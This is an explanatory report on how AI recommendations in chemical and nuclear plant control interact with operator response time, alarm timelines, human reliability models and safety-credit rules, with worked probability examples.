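# Operator Response Time and Behaviour in AI-Assisted Industrial Control

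## How an AI recommendation reaches a plant

Chemical plants, refineries, pipelines and power stations run mostly under automatic control. Instruments measure pressures, temperatures and flows, computers compare the measurements with target values, and valves and pumps adjust in response. A few operators in a control room monitor the process and step in when the automation cannot handle a problem. Companies and researchers have begun to add AI systems that read the plant's data and recommend actions to the operators, such as opening a valve further or slowing a pump. A recommendation has no effect until something carries it out, so the good or harm it does depends not only on whether it was right but also on how quickly the operator acts, what the operator checks first, and what the automatic equipment does afterwards.

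### A tank under nitrogen

A methanol storage tank is a simple example. Methanol vapour burns, so plants fill the space above the liquid with nitrogen to keep oxygen out, usually at a pressure only about one per cent above atmospheric. When a pump draws methanol from the tank, the gas expands and its pressure falls, so a valve lets in more nitrogen. If the nitrogen does not arrive, the pressure drops below that of the air outside. Air then leaks in and can form a flammable mixture, and in the worst case the outside pressure crushes the tank.

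Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, built such a tank into a simulated formaldehyde plant and had 92 volunteers, most of them chemical engineering students, operate the plant. In one scenario the automatic pressure control fails and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand; the task gets harder when the nitrogen stops while the pump keeps drawing methanol. In another the main nitrogen supply fails and the backup starts slowly, so the operator must also limit the pump's flow. The researchers ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: safe, a trace of air in the tank, a large amount of air in the tank, plant shutdown, and implosion.

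### The links in order

Suppose the pressure control has failed and an AI system recommends a nitrogen flow of 5 cubic metres per hour. That figure is a setpoint, the value a controller has to hold.

The recommendation starts with the pressure sensor. If the sensor reads high, the nitrogen blanket appears adequate while air is leaking in, and the error carries through every later step. Readings also arrive at intervals. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, gives 5 seconds and 60 seconds as example intervals for collecting data from distant equipment at a control centre.

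Sensor readings go to the controllers and to a data store called a historian. Historians often compress and average the data they keep, so a brief dip in pressure can be lost. An AI system that reads the historian instead of the live signal works with slightly old and smoothed data.

The model turns those data into a recommendation. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) explains how the formaldehyde simulator's AI aid does this. One part, a probabilistic model that encodes expert knowledge and the plant's physics, identifies the likely fault, selects the matching procedure and gives a range for the control value. Another part, which learned by trial and error while interacting with the process, computes an exact value. The aid shows the exact value only when it lies inside the range. Otherwise it shows the operator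 only the procedure and the range.

Language models need a firmer check because they may invent component names or ignore a valve's limits. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) put a separate validator between the model and the plant. The validator can check a proposal against the plant's structure and rules, which takes almost no time, or run it in a simulation, which is slower but catches more errors. If the proposal is rejected, the model tries again, up to a set number of attempts, after which an engineered fallback takes over. The time available for all of this depends on the process, from tens of seconds per decision in slow supervisory tasks to far less in fast control loops.

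The recommendation next appears on the operator's screen, where trends, procedures and the alarm list also need attention. In the simulator, a box blinks when the advice changes, and it can identify a fault before the alarm sounds. On a busy screen, a recommendation can still go unread, or change while the operator is carrying out the previous version.

The operator can follow the recommendation, change it, refuse it, or set it aside while checking something else. Even following it takes several steps. For the nitrogen valve, a participant had to switch from automatic to manual and then adjust the flow, and a slip at that point results in a wrong action even if the advice was correct.

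The controller receives the new setpoint and moves the valve until the measured flow matches. It may clip the value to its configured limits, and an interlock, a rule that forbids certain moves in certain plant states, may block it. A controller may also accept a setpoint that the plant cannot reach. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a temperature target when the cooling is already at full capacity.

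The valve then has to move, and nitrogen has to be available. If the nitrogen supply has failed, opening the valve achieves nothing, and the tank needs the backup supply and a slower pump. Even when the operator has done everything correctly, the pressure recovers only as gas accumulates. This is the process delay, the time the plant takes to respond after a valve or pump has moved.

The safety system backs up all these links. It is independent equipment that shuts the plant down when a measurement crosses a limit, whatever the operator or the AI does. NIST describes it as a set of sensors, logic and final elements such as valves, often wholly separate from the control system that runs the plant in normal operation, though some newer designs let the two communicate. It is one protection layer, meaning one independent barrier between a fault and harm. Relief valves and alarms that an operator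 answers are others. Because the safety system responds to measurements such as pressure and not to the recommendation itself, it can stop the consequences of bad advice only after the advice has changed conditions in the plant, and it does so by shutting the plant down.

Engineers commonly sort industrial control equipment into levels, a scheme that the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, use in their joint guidance on AI in industrial control. Sensors and valves are at level 0 and local controllers at level 1. Level 2 holds the supervisory computers and operator screens for one unit, level 3 the site-wide systems, including the historian, and levels 4 and 5 the business network. The agencies write that predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially on data exported from the plant. Exported data must pass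 up through the levels before a model can use them, and the resulting action must pass back down. The agencies warn that cloud connections add delay, and that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

### Advisory, approval and closed-loop modes

How much of this chain stands between the model and the valve depends on the mode of operation. In advisory mode the AI proposes and the operator carries out the action by hand. The formaldehyde aid works this way: the participant acknowledges the suggestion and then sets the valve. In approval mode the AI prepares the action and the system carries it out once the operator accepts. Abbas and colleagues propose a later version of their aid along these lines, which would estimate from the plant logs whether the operator is likely to cope and, if not, ask permission to automate the recovery. In closed-loop mode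 the AI's output goes to the controllers without a human decision each time. (Control engineers also use "closed loop" for any ordinary feedback controller, so the phrase alone does not imply AI.)

Two frameworks from August 2026 make roughly similar distinctions. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a test method for industrial advice from language models, defines three levels of authority. *A-CPES* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI agents in energy systems by the point at which a human can stop them.

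| Mode | Who puts the action into effect | Misra and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The operator, by hand | Advisory: explains, prioritises, suggests checks or escalation | Advisory closure: a human passes every cycle, over hours to days |
| Approval | The system, after the operator accepts | Supervised: proposes bounded corrective actions for approval | Approval closure: a human checks selected stages, over minutes to hours |
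| Closed-loop | The control system, without a decision each time | Constrained autonomous: acts within a fixed envelope | Envelope closure: a human steps in on an excursion, over seconds to minutes |

The time scales in the last column come from electricity dispatch. They do not apply to a control room, where the tank's operator uses advisory mode within minutes, but the reasoning behind them does. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a grid plan changes every fifteen minutes, a person who must understand and act on each output becomes the bottleneck.

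Closed-loop mode removes that bottleneck but brings a different problem, as an accident at an air-separation plant in Nanjing shows. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a predictive controller there that calculated its moves from a model of the process and adjusted oxygen output automatically. An engineer's calibration left one key measurement about 2.6 per cent below its true value. The controller acted on the false reading and drove the plant towards a nitrogen blockage. The operators did not understand its odd moves and switched it off only when an indicator fell to 97 per cent and triggered an alarm. Their manual recovery was so slow that the indicator fell below 92 per cent, the level at which production must stop. The accident lasted six hours.

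### A quiet hour and an upset

In a quiet hour the operator mostly scans displays, occasionally adjusting a setpoint or answering an alarm. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a dairy plant where one operator and one shift supervisor run everything from a single room in twelve-hour shifts, and one of them sometimes has to leave. Amazu and colleagues point out that long monitoring leaves operators "out of the loop", yet they become critical when the automation fails. They lose situation awareness, the knowledge of the plant's current state, what caused it and what will happen next. Their manual skill also fades. Zhang and colleagues note that an AI agent's own performance figures would not reveal this loss, and would require periodic drills in which staff take over without the agent.

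An upset, or abnormal situation, is a disturbance that the normal controllers cannot correct. The operator has to read alarms, trends, procedures and plant diagrams to find the cause and choose a move that avoids a shutdown. In Control Global's *Digital Cognition fuels collaboration at Honeywell*, Honeywell's automation technology chief, who is promoting an advisory product, says operators run the plant effectively in steady periods but face a deluge of alarms and data at other times.

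The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' body, estimates that an operator needs about ten minutes on average to evaluate an alarm, correct the problem and see the reading start to recover. The target in steady running is therefore about one alarm every ten minutes. An alarm flood is a rate higher than the operator can manage, commonly more than ten alarms in ten minutes. At ten minutes each, ten alarms would take a hundred minutes to handle. That overstates the load, since many alarms in a flood share one cause, but someone still has to identify the cause. Planned changes can also be demanding. At the Nanjing plant, changing oxygen output by 5 per cent manually takes 80 to 100 operator actions in 20 minutes, or one every 12 to 15 seconds.

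Operators want advice most when they are under pressure and have the least time to check it. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice, or to assume that nothing is wrong when the system gives no warning, despite other evidence to the contrary.

### Acting too late and acting too fast

An operator can act too late on good advice or quickly on bad advice, and the evidence on AI-assisted operation divides between these two failures. In the first case, for example, the aid correctly recommends the backup nitrogen supply, but the operator spends several minutes confirming the recommendation or dealing with other alarms, and the slow-starting backup delivers its gas after air has entered the tank. The response time, from the fault or alarm to the operator's corrective action, has left too little of the available time, which runs from the same starting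 point until no action can prevent the consequence. In the second case, the operator might quickly cut the nitrogen flow because a faulty sensor has led the model to report high pressure.

Measures that reduce either mistaken responses to false alerts or delays in responding to true ones tend to increase the other. In the dairy example, a faulty sensor triggers an alert that a milk container is empty, and the operator is supposed to respond by starting an automatic flush with cleaning fluid. To check the container, the operator has to leave the control room for about 15 minutes, climb a ladder and open the lid. If the operator skips the check, detergent goes into the milk, and workers on the cheese line find out about five minutes later when the product comes out green. An operator who always checks loses about 15 minutes on every true alert.

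Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which most human errors in accidents were failures to act (40 per cent) or delayed actions (31 per cent). The rest were actions that made matters worse (24 per cent) and inefficient actions (5 per cent). These figures cover human error in general, and operators with an AI adviser might well err in different proportions. The Nanjing accident involved both a wrong move by the algorithm and a late takeover by the people.

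### Why accuracy does not give the risk

The CISA and ACSC guidance defines risk as the probability of a harmful event together with the size of its consequences. A model's accuracy is relevant to part of the probability but does not measure the consequences. Accuracy tests also usually score the diagnosis, while the plant responds to the action. Misra and colleagues list the ways in which a correct diagnosis can still lead to an unacceptable action: the action may violate a procedure, rely on a suspect measurement, exceed the authority of whoever proposes it, or come after the process has crossed a safety boundary. Conversely, a model that has not found the cause may still give the best available advice by recommending holding steady and checking an instrument.

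Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, note that an agent may identify a fault correctly but still recommend an action that makes the plant shut down sooner. In four cases in their simulated plant, all involving lost condenser cooling, none of the single actions they evaluated led to recovery, so even a perfect diagnosis would not have made any of them work.

Operators may respond late to correct warnings even when the model is highly accurate. Suppose a model judges the tank once a minute and is right 99.9 per cent of the time when there is no fault. It makes 1,440 judgements a day and raises one or two false warnings a day on average. If a real fault occurs every three months, and each error produces a separate warning, the operator sees about 130 false warnings for each true one. That experience gives the operator good reason to respond slowly to a real warning.

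The effect of an error then depends on the state of the plant. If the recommended nitrogen flow is ten per cent too low while the pump is stopped, the error has no effect because the tank needs almost no nitrogen. With the pump at full power, the shortfall builds up and the pressure falls. Whether air gets in then depends on the low-pressure alarm, the operator's response to it, and how soon the extra nitrogen reaches the tank.

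## How much time an operator has: models of response and delay

Alarm engineers use a timeline from fault to consequence to judge whether an operator can respond in time. It comes from two closely related standards, the American ISA-18.2, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (International Society of Automation [ISA], 2016), and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, which the British standards body BSI (2015) also publishes. Both define an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator, so a message that calls for no action is not an alarm.

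### From fault to consequence

In the methanol tank, the timeline starts when the nitrogen control fails. For a while nobody can know, because the pressure is still in its normal range. The alarm sounds when the pressure falls below a limit. The operator then has to notice the alarm (detection), work out why the pressure is falling and what to do about it (diagnosis), and switch the valve to manual and set the flow (action). The extra nitrogen needs time to raise the pressure, which is the process delay. The consequence, air leaking into the tank, follows if the pressure falls too far first. The response therefore succeeds only if

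detection + diagnosis + action + process delay < time from alarm to consequence.

An AI aid can shorten the three human steps but cannot speed up the gas. It can also recommend an action that takes effect sooner, such as slowing the pump.

Engineers call the right-hand side the process safety time and estimate it from the physics of the plant. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, use a simple formula:

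process safety time = (dangerous value − alarm limit) / rate of change.

One of their examples is a gas compressor in a para-xylene plant. The gas normally leaves it at 62°C, the alarm sounds at 80°C and the design limit is 120°C. If the temperature rose by a hypothetical 8°C a minute, the operator and the plant together would have five minutes to respond between the alarm and the design limit. Setting the alarm at 70°C would add 75 seconds, but the normal temperature would then be only 8°C below the alarm setting, and ordinary fluctuations would set it off more often.

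Real rates of change vary as an upset develops, so Akintoye and Harrow checked their hand calculations in a dynamic simulation. They simulated the rise in gas temperature upstream of the compressor when the refrigerant valve closes, a blocked outlet at the top of a distillation column, and a falling liquid level at the column's base. In all three cases the process safety time was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide, recommends as the minimum time for an operator to respond to a safety alarm. They concluded that none of the three alarms could serve as a protection layer.

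Estimates of the time available to an operator depend on when the clock starts. The safety standard IEC 61511 measures process safety time from the failure itself, whereas Akintoye and Harrow's formula starts at the alarm limit. The difference is the period in which the process drifts unnoticed. This may last seconds after a sudden valve closure, but with a slow leak or a drifting sensor it may be most of the total. A designer who counts this period as operator time includes minutes in which the operator had no reason to act.

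Experiments have the same difficulty. Amazu and colleagues measured all times from when they introduced the fault, 60 seconds into the run, not from the alarm. In the failed pressure control scenario, the "reaction time" ended when the participant switched the nitrogen valve to manual, the "response time" at the last adjustment of the valve, and the "recovery time" when the low-pressure alarm cleared. Only the recovery time includes the process delay. Someone who took the reaction time for the whole response would greatly overestimate how much time the participants had to spare.

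The available time ends before the process safety time does, by the length of the process delay. Some methods instead count the whole window as available and add the process delay to the time the response requires. Either convention works, but an analyst who mixes them counts the delay twice or leaves it out.

### Turning time into a probability

Comparing a fixed response time with a fixed time available shows only whether the response would come in time. Because operators and faults vary, engineers who design safeguards need to know how often it will come too late. They can estimate human performance but cannot calculate it, as ISA (2016) cautions in an article on alarms. The methods for estimating it developed mostly in nuclear power, where the field is called human reliability analysis.

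The most used method in human reliability analysis is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Guttmann and Swain's 1983 *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis with Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* set out the method and included a curve for diagnosis. The curve plots the probability that the crew has still not diagnosed an event correctly against the time since they noticed something was wrong. The middle estimate is 0.1 at ten minutes, 0.01 at twenty, 0.001 at thirty and 0.0001 at an hour. Lines above and below it show the uncertainty, which is a factor of ten either way for much of the range.

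To use the curve, an analyst subtracts the time the action takes from the time available and reads off the failure probability for the remainder. Suppose a crew has 35 minutes, and operating the valves takes 15. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, for which the curve gives a failure probability of about 0.01. The analyst then adds the chance of a slip in carrying out the action, which THERP covers in separate tables.

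The THERP curve is the same for every event, apart from a few adjustments. HCR/ORE (Human Cognitive Reliability/Operator Reliability Experiments), which the American utilities' research institute EPRI published in 1992, allows each action its own curve. The analyst supplies two numbers: the median response time, within which half of all crews have responded, and σ (sigma), which measures how widely crews differ. The method then treats response times as lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow the usual bell curve. This suits human response times because they cannot fall below zero and a few crews take very much longer than the rest. The probability of a late response is

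P(late) = 1 − Φ( ln(available time / median) / σ ),

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The expression inside Φ is the margin: how many times the median fits into the available time, on a logarithmic scale, divided by the spread.

Analysts take the median response time from simulator runs at their own plant, published experiments or operators' estimates. They can also adjust a nominal value for the circumstances. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) multiplies the nominal median by three factors, for experience, stress and the quality of the interface between operator and plant. Heavy workload raises the median by 28 per cent, an excellent interface cuts it by 22 per cent and a poor one raises it by 78 per cent. A nominal five minutes under heavy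 workload therefore becomes 5.0 minutes with an excellent interface and 11.4 minutes with a poor one.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator has 600 seconds from the alarm until it is too late to act, and σ is 0.8. All inputs in this example are illustrative and come from no particular plant. A σ of 0.8 means one response in twenty takes more than 3.7 times the median.

If the median response time is 120 seconds, the available time is five times the median. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61, and dividing that by 0.8 gives 2.01. About 2 per cent of a bell curve lies above that value, so P(late) is about 0.02.

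If the median response time is 300 seconds, the available time is twice the median. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, the margin is 0.87, and P(late) is about 0.19. A typical operator finishes with five minutes to spare, but nearly one response in five comes too late, which comparing only the average response with the available time would not show.

### What an AI aid changes

An AI aid can change both inputs to the formula. If it detects the fault before the ordinary alarm, it adds available time. If it offers a diagnosis, it shortens the median response time. The operator then has to decide whether to believe the aid, and the time spent checking lengthens the median again.

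The table starts from the slower case, with a median of 300 seconds. In its scenarios, the aid warns three minutes early or its diagnosis saves two minutes, and checking adds varying amounts of time. For simplicity, σ stays at 0.8 throughout.

| Case | Available time | Median response | P(late) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 600 s | 300 s | 0.19 |
| Warning 3 minutes earlier | 780 s | 300 s | 0.12 |
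| Ready diagnosis, no checking | 600 s | 180 s | 0.07 |
| Ready diagnosis, 90 s of checking | 600 s | 270 s | 0.16 |
| Early warning, ready diagnosis, 90 s of checking | 780 s | 270 s | 0.09 |
| Ready diagnosis, 4 minutes of checking | 600 s | 420 s | 0.33 |

Ninety seconds of checking uses up most of the benefit of the diagnosis. Two minutes would use up all of it, and four minutes would leave the operator worse off than without the aid. Some checks take longer than the entire window, such as the dairy operator's 15-minute trip to the milk container when the window is ten minutes.

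The three minutes gained from the early warning also depend on the operator starting work when it appears. An operator who has seen many false warnings may wait for the ordinary alarm to confirm the latest one, and so start no sooner than without the aid.

The mode of operation determines which parts of the response an aid can shorten. In advisory mode, it can shorten detection and diagnosis. In approval mode, it can also shorten most of the action time. The operator still has to check the aid's output in both modes, and in approval mode checking may become most of the operator's work. Closed-loop mode removes the operator's decision from the total response time, but the process delay remains.

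Holding σ constant is the weakest part of this calculation. Users of HCR/ORE assume that factors such as training or the interface change the median but not the spread. An AI adviser could easily change the spread, because some operators will accept its advice at once and others will investigate. Suppose half of them accept, with a median of 120 seconds, and half check thoroughly, with a median of 480 seconds. The overall median is 240 seconds, and the formula with σ at 0.8 gives a 0.13 probability of a late response. The correct figure is 0.21, since about 2 per cent of the first group are late and 39 per cent of the second. An average response time from a trial of an AI aid would not show this, so a trial needs to report the slow responses separately.

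### What the curves rest on

These numbers look more precise than they are. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, compared the main methods in 2006 and found that only a few of the probabilities in THERP were based even partly on measurements, and that even those had probably needed adapting to nuclear plants. The rest were the expert judgement of Guttmann and Swain, who had spent decades studying people and machines in industry and the military. Kohlhepp (2005) writes in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments* that data on human error in control rooms are so scarce that judgement is a key element of any such analysis.

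HCR/ORE has a stronger basis in data because it was developed from timed exercises in nuclear simulators. In an earlier study that the NRC published, 24 groups of operators went through ten exercises in a simulated boiling-water reactor while a computer recorded their response times. But if a plant has too few simulator runs of its own, analysts have to use EPRI's values or ask the plant's operators how long they would take. Kancev and Hausherr point out that HCR/ORE gives no guidance on controlling bias in those answers.

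The two engineers, who work at the Gösgen nuclear plant in Switzerland, also tested how much the choice of method matters. They took 25 emergency actions from their plant's risk model and estimated the diagnosis part of each with THERP and then with HCR/ORE, leaving everything else the same. For one action, with a median of nearly two hours, the total probability of failure rose from 0.0045 to 0.053, about twelvefold. For another, it fell from 0.014 to 0.0034. The plant's estimated frequency of core damage was about a third lower with HCR/ORE. If an AI aid appeared to cut the risk by a third in such a model, its effect would be no larger than that of changing the method.

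A deeper objection is that time curves use the minutes available as a proxy for every cause of failure. According to the NRC evaluation, HCR/ORE in practice assumes that diagnosis will not fail given enough time. But a crew that has misread the situation may stay wrong for as long as the scenario lasts.

*Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) reports how often crews made diagnosis errors in 18 simulated tasks. Advanced MCRs here are main control rooms with digital displays and computerised procedures. Nine crews took part at a Korean simulator and up to fourteen at the Halden research simulator. In one task the crews had 100 minutes, and all nine failed. In two other tasks, crews had 32 minutes each, and none of ten crews failed the first while seven of ten failed the second. Two tasks allowed only four minutes,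 and no crew failed one of them while every crew failed the other.

Kim and colleagues used these results to update the THERP curve. They estimated the effect of conditions such as stress, training and teamwork so that the curve would describe ordinary conditions. The updated curve was higher than the original between 10 and 30 minutes and lower below 10. At 100 minutes it still gave a probability of about 0.00007, or 1 in 15,000. An engineer who looked up only the time would have got that figure for the task that all nine crews had failed.

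The low end of the curve is also very hard to test. When no crew failed, Kim and colleagues estimated the error probability as the value that would give a 50% chance of seeing no failures. With fourteen crews, that value is 0.048. By the same rule, supporting a figure of 0.0001 would take nearly 7,000 crew runs without a failure. No simulator programme comes near that number, so the small probabilities for long times are extrapolations.

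Applying nuclear curves to a chemical plant adds further uncertainty. The crews at Halden were a supervisor and two reactor operators, all licensed and working from detailed emergency procedures. A single operator in a dairy plant has no colleague to catch a mistake. Analysts have nonetheless used THERP in the chemical and maritime industries. Even for nuclear power, the THERP handbook describes operators using paper procedures, analogue gauges and alarm tiles, and working with an AI aid on a screen is further still from those conditions.

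### Late and wrong as separate failures

Newer methods treat time as one cause of failure among several. In NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, which came out in 2022, the analyst estimates two probabilities. Pt is the chance that the response takes longer than the time available, even though the crew works normally and makes no mistakes. Pc is the chance that the crew has enough time and still gets it wrong, through failure to detect, understand, decide, act or coordinate with other teams. The total is

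P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt).

Time pressure is counted in Pc because hurrying makes mistakes more likely. The analyst assesses 20 conditions that influence performance and raise Pc, such as unfamiliar scenarios, unreliable information and interruptions.

The NRC method also treats the available time as uncertain, whereas older analyses often used a single value. In one example, the median response time is 20 minutes and the median available time is 30 minutes. If the analyst fixes the available time at 30 minutes, Pt is 0.00013. If both times are uncertain, Pt is 0.0029, about twenty times higher, because a slow crew sometimes has to deal with a fast-moving fault. Another reasonable distribution for the available time raises Pt to 0.025.

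*Time uncertainty analysis method for level 2 human reliability analysis* (Suh, Kim and Park, 2021) applies the same comparison of two distributions to severe reactor accidents. It counts the time to verify that a measure has worked as part of the time required. The NRC likewise lists confirming the instruments, verifying the diagnosis and reaching agreement in the team among the steps that take time. A model of an AI aid should also count the time an operator spends checking the aid's advice as part of the time required.

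Analysts at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tried several distributions on completion times that EPRI had published, and the lognormal fitted best. From the same times they derived a σ of 0.28, which the NRC offers for the spread of response times in control rooms. In the worked example above, that value would cut the probability of a late response from 0.19 to 0.007 for the 300-second median, and from 0.02 to a few in a billion for the 120-second median. The last figure is too low to be a believable failure rate for an operator. With a probability that small, lateness adds almost nothing to the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from Pc.

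IDHEAS still relies on judgement. For the version that covers events at operating reactors, the NRC had a panel of experts estimate the error probabilities. The time estimates are also still open to discussion. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) describes a workshop, held two years after the method came out, at which six specialists from the NRC and industry shared their experience of estimating time required and time available. However, separating Pc from Pt does let analysts account for errors that a time curve leaves out.

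HCR/ORE covers failures to act but not wrong actions or their effects on the plant. This limitation matters for AI advice because, under HCR/ORE, an operator who carries out a wrong recommendation within the time limit has still responded in time.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an aid cuts the median response from 300 to 120 seconds, so that Pt falls from 0.19 to 0.02. Without the aid, the operator takes the wrong action in 2 per cent of cases, and the total probability of failure is 0.21. If the aid's mistakes raise that 2 per cent to 10, the total is 0.12 and the aid has still helped. At 20 per cent the total is 0.22, slightly worse than with no aid, although the operator responds more than twice as fast. These totals treat all failures alike, but a late response leaves the safety system to deal with the original fault, while a wrong action may bring on the consequence sooner.

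Under the NRC's criteria, an analyst may count on an operator to correct a wrong action only if the action is reversible, a signal shows that it has failed, somebody is watching for that signal, and enough time is left. A fast response leaves more time, since an operator who acts two minutes into a ten-minute window has eight minutes to notice the mistake. But the NRC warns that correction is less likely when it depends on the same circumstances that led to the error. An operator who followed bad advice because a pressure sensor was reading high, and who then checks the same sensor or AI aid to see whether the action worked, has little chance of discovering the mistake in time.

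## How much credit safety rules give the operator

Plant designers rarely have response-time data for each alarm, so they follow rules that set how far they may rely on the operator. Most of these rules were written before AI systems began advising operators. They assume that the operator responds with a certain speed and reliability, and that whatever caused the fault has not also misled the operator. Experiments and plant records can show whether these assumptions still hold when an AI system advises the operator.

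### A tenfold credit for answering an alarm

Chemical plants and refineries commonly use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), one of the methods in IEC 61511. For a single accident scenario, the analyst estimates how often the event that starts it occurs, then multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failure on demand, which is the probability that the layer fails when the plant needs it.

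Suppose, using invented figures, that the methanol tank's nitrogen control fails once in ten years. A trip stops the pump when the pressure falls too low, and it fails once in a hundred demands. With no other barrier, the tank implodes 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. If the company tolerates such an accident only once in ten thousand years, it needs another tenfold reduction, which an alarm answered by an operator can provide. Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives 0.1 as the usual probability of failure on demand for the alarm and operator together. This lowers the frequency to 0.0001 a year, which just meets the limit.

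The rule therefore assumes that nine responses in ten succeed. The remaining one in ten covers dead alarms, slow operators and wrong valves combined. In the lognormal model with a σ of 0.8, late responses alone would exceed one in ten if the available time were less than 2.8 times the median response time.

IEC 61511 sets four tests for any protection layer, which GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, lists as independence, specificity, dependability and auditability.

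A protection layer is independent if neither the event that started the scenario nor the failure of another layer can disable it. For alarms, engineers check the hardware. According to The Petro Solutions, the alarm must not share transmitters, valves, networks or input cards with whatever failed, and analysts need particular care when the control system both caused the trouble and runs the alarm. The alarm needs its own sensor because, if the tank's pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading, the controller stops adding nitrogen and an alarm on the same sensor doesn't sound.

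Specificity means the layer deals with this particular hazard. A low-pressure alarm with a written response (switch the valve to manual, raise the nitrogen flow, slow the pump) meets this test much more easily than a general message that the tank is behaving abnormally.

Dependability covers the operator's chance of noticing, deciding and acting in time. Akintoye and Harrow refused to count their three alarms as protection layers because the plant left the operator too little time to respond. The difficulty of the task also matters. *LOPA Validating Human IPLs and IEs* (2011), a paper on checking human protection layers, ties difficulty to the number of similar switches or valves an operator could confuse, the other tasks in hand, the number of people involved, and any judgement or calculation required. Most tasks in a chemical plant are simple by this measure, but an operator answering an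 alarm almost always has something else to do. Kacprzak (2011) likewise treats the alarm system as only part of the protection layer, so its designers have to allow for the operator's limits.

Auditability means that the plant can test the protection layer and keep records. Plants test operators with drills, and a failure probability of 0.1 is high enough to check this way. If operators answer an alarm correctly and in time in 29 drills in a row, the plant can be 95 per cent confident that the failure probability is below 0.1. The result overstates the operators' reliability, because they know during a drill that something is about to happen.

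*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) sets out methods for checking human responses. These methods filled appendices in a 2012 draft of the industry's guidelines, but only a small fraction of that material appeared in the final book, published in 2015. The paper also justifies relying on operators on the grounds that they can recognise a false alarm and prevent a needless shutdown, whereas a simple trip acts on whatever its sensor reads.

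*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* distinguishes an operator who corrects a deviation from one whose error causes it. If an operator sets the nitrogen flow too low, for example, the analyst must count that mistake as an initiating event in the calculation.

### No credit in the first minutes

Nuclear designers make a stricter assumption for the start of an accident. They assume that operators do nothing useful for a fixed period, commonly 30 minutes in Europe, and must show that automatic systems keep the reactor safe during that time. The THERP curve gives a crew a 99.9 per cent chance of having diagnosed the event by then, so the assumption gives no credit for much that operators would probably do correctly. In exchange, the safety case does not depend on how a startled crew reads a screen full of alarms.

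The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 also uses time to divide work between people and machines. If the plant needs an action sooner than the standard allows for an operator, the action has to be automatic. An early NRC report describes the origin of this approach. The group that developed it acknowledged that it lacked adequate data on operators in severe accidents. But designers and regulators needed a guideline for deciding which safety actions could be left to people, so the group drew up interim criteria based on response time.

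For later actions, the NRC compares the time available with the time required. Its 2007 report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852) applies this comparison to one case, in which operators leave the control room after a fire to work valves and switches by hand so that the reactor can shut down safely. The method also suits other actions.

The time required is measured from the cue for the action and includes fetching procedures and tools, walking to the equipment and checking that the action had the intended effect. Someone times a crew carrying out the action as realistically as the plant permits. The action is feasible if the time required is shorter than the time available, allowing for uncertainty in the time available.

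In the NRC's example, a crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable. To show reliability, the plant has to allow extra time for conditions the demonstration could not reproduce, such as smoke, a locked door, a stiff handwheel, a slower crew or a faulty radio. In 2004 an expert panel suggested doubling the demonstrated time, so an action that took 12 minutes would need 24 minutes available. The NRC published the panel's reasoning but did not make doubling a requirement.

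A factor-of-two margin gives less protection when crews' response times vary more. In the earlier example with this margin, one response in five came late when σ was 0.8, but fewer than one in a hundred when σ was 0.28.

The NRC staff also expect written procedures, training, enough people with no other duties during the fire, and working instruments that show the need for the action and confirm its result. Plants generally should not count on equipment that the fire could damage. The NRC accepts that its method may not be able to show that an action is reliable when the task is complicated and only tens of minutes are available. A plant that cannot meet the criteria must change the action or install other protection, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers.

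An AI aid might shorten the diagnosis in such a demonstration. By the same logic, the aid, its servers, its network and the sensors that feed it would then have to keep working during the emergency. A plant could test this by running the demonstration with and without the aid. If the crew succeeds only with the aid, the plant is relying on the aid as well as the crew.

The NRC already reviews plant modifications that could significantly affect safety by changing what operators do, or the order, speed or workload of their tasks. Its usual concern is a plant that replaces an automatic action with a manual one. Higgins and O'Hara (2000) drew up criteria for this case in *Proposed Approach for Reviewing Changes to Risk-Important Human Actions*. An AI adviser that changed how a crew decides on an action in the safety case would seem to fall under the same wording.

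### What cybersecurity agencies ask of plants that use AI

Nine agencies from seven countries published CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. Operational technology is equipment that monitors or controls physical processes. The document is voluntary and starts from the premise that "humans are responsible for functional safety".

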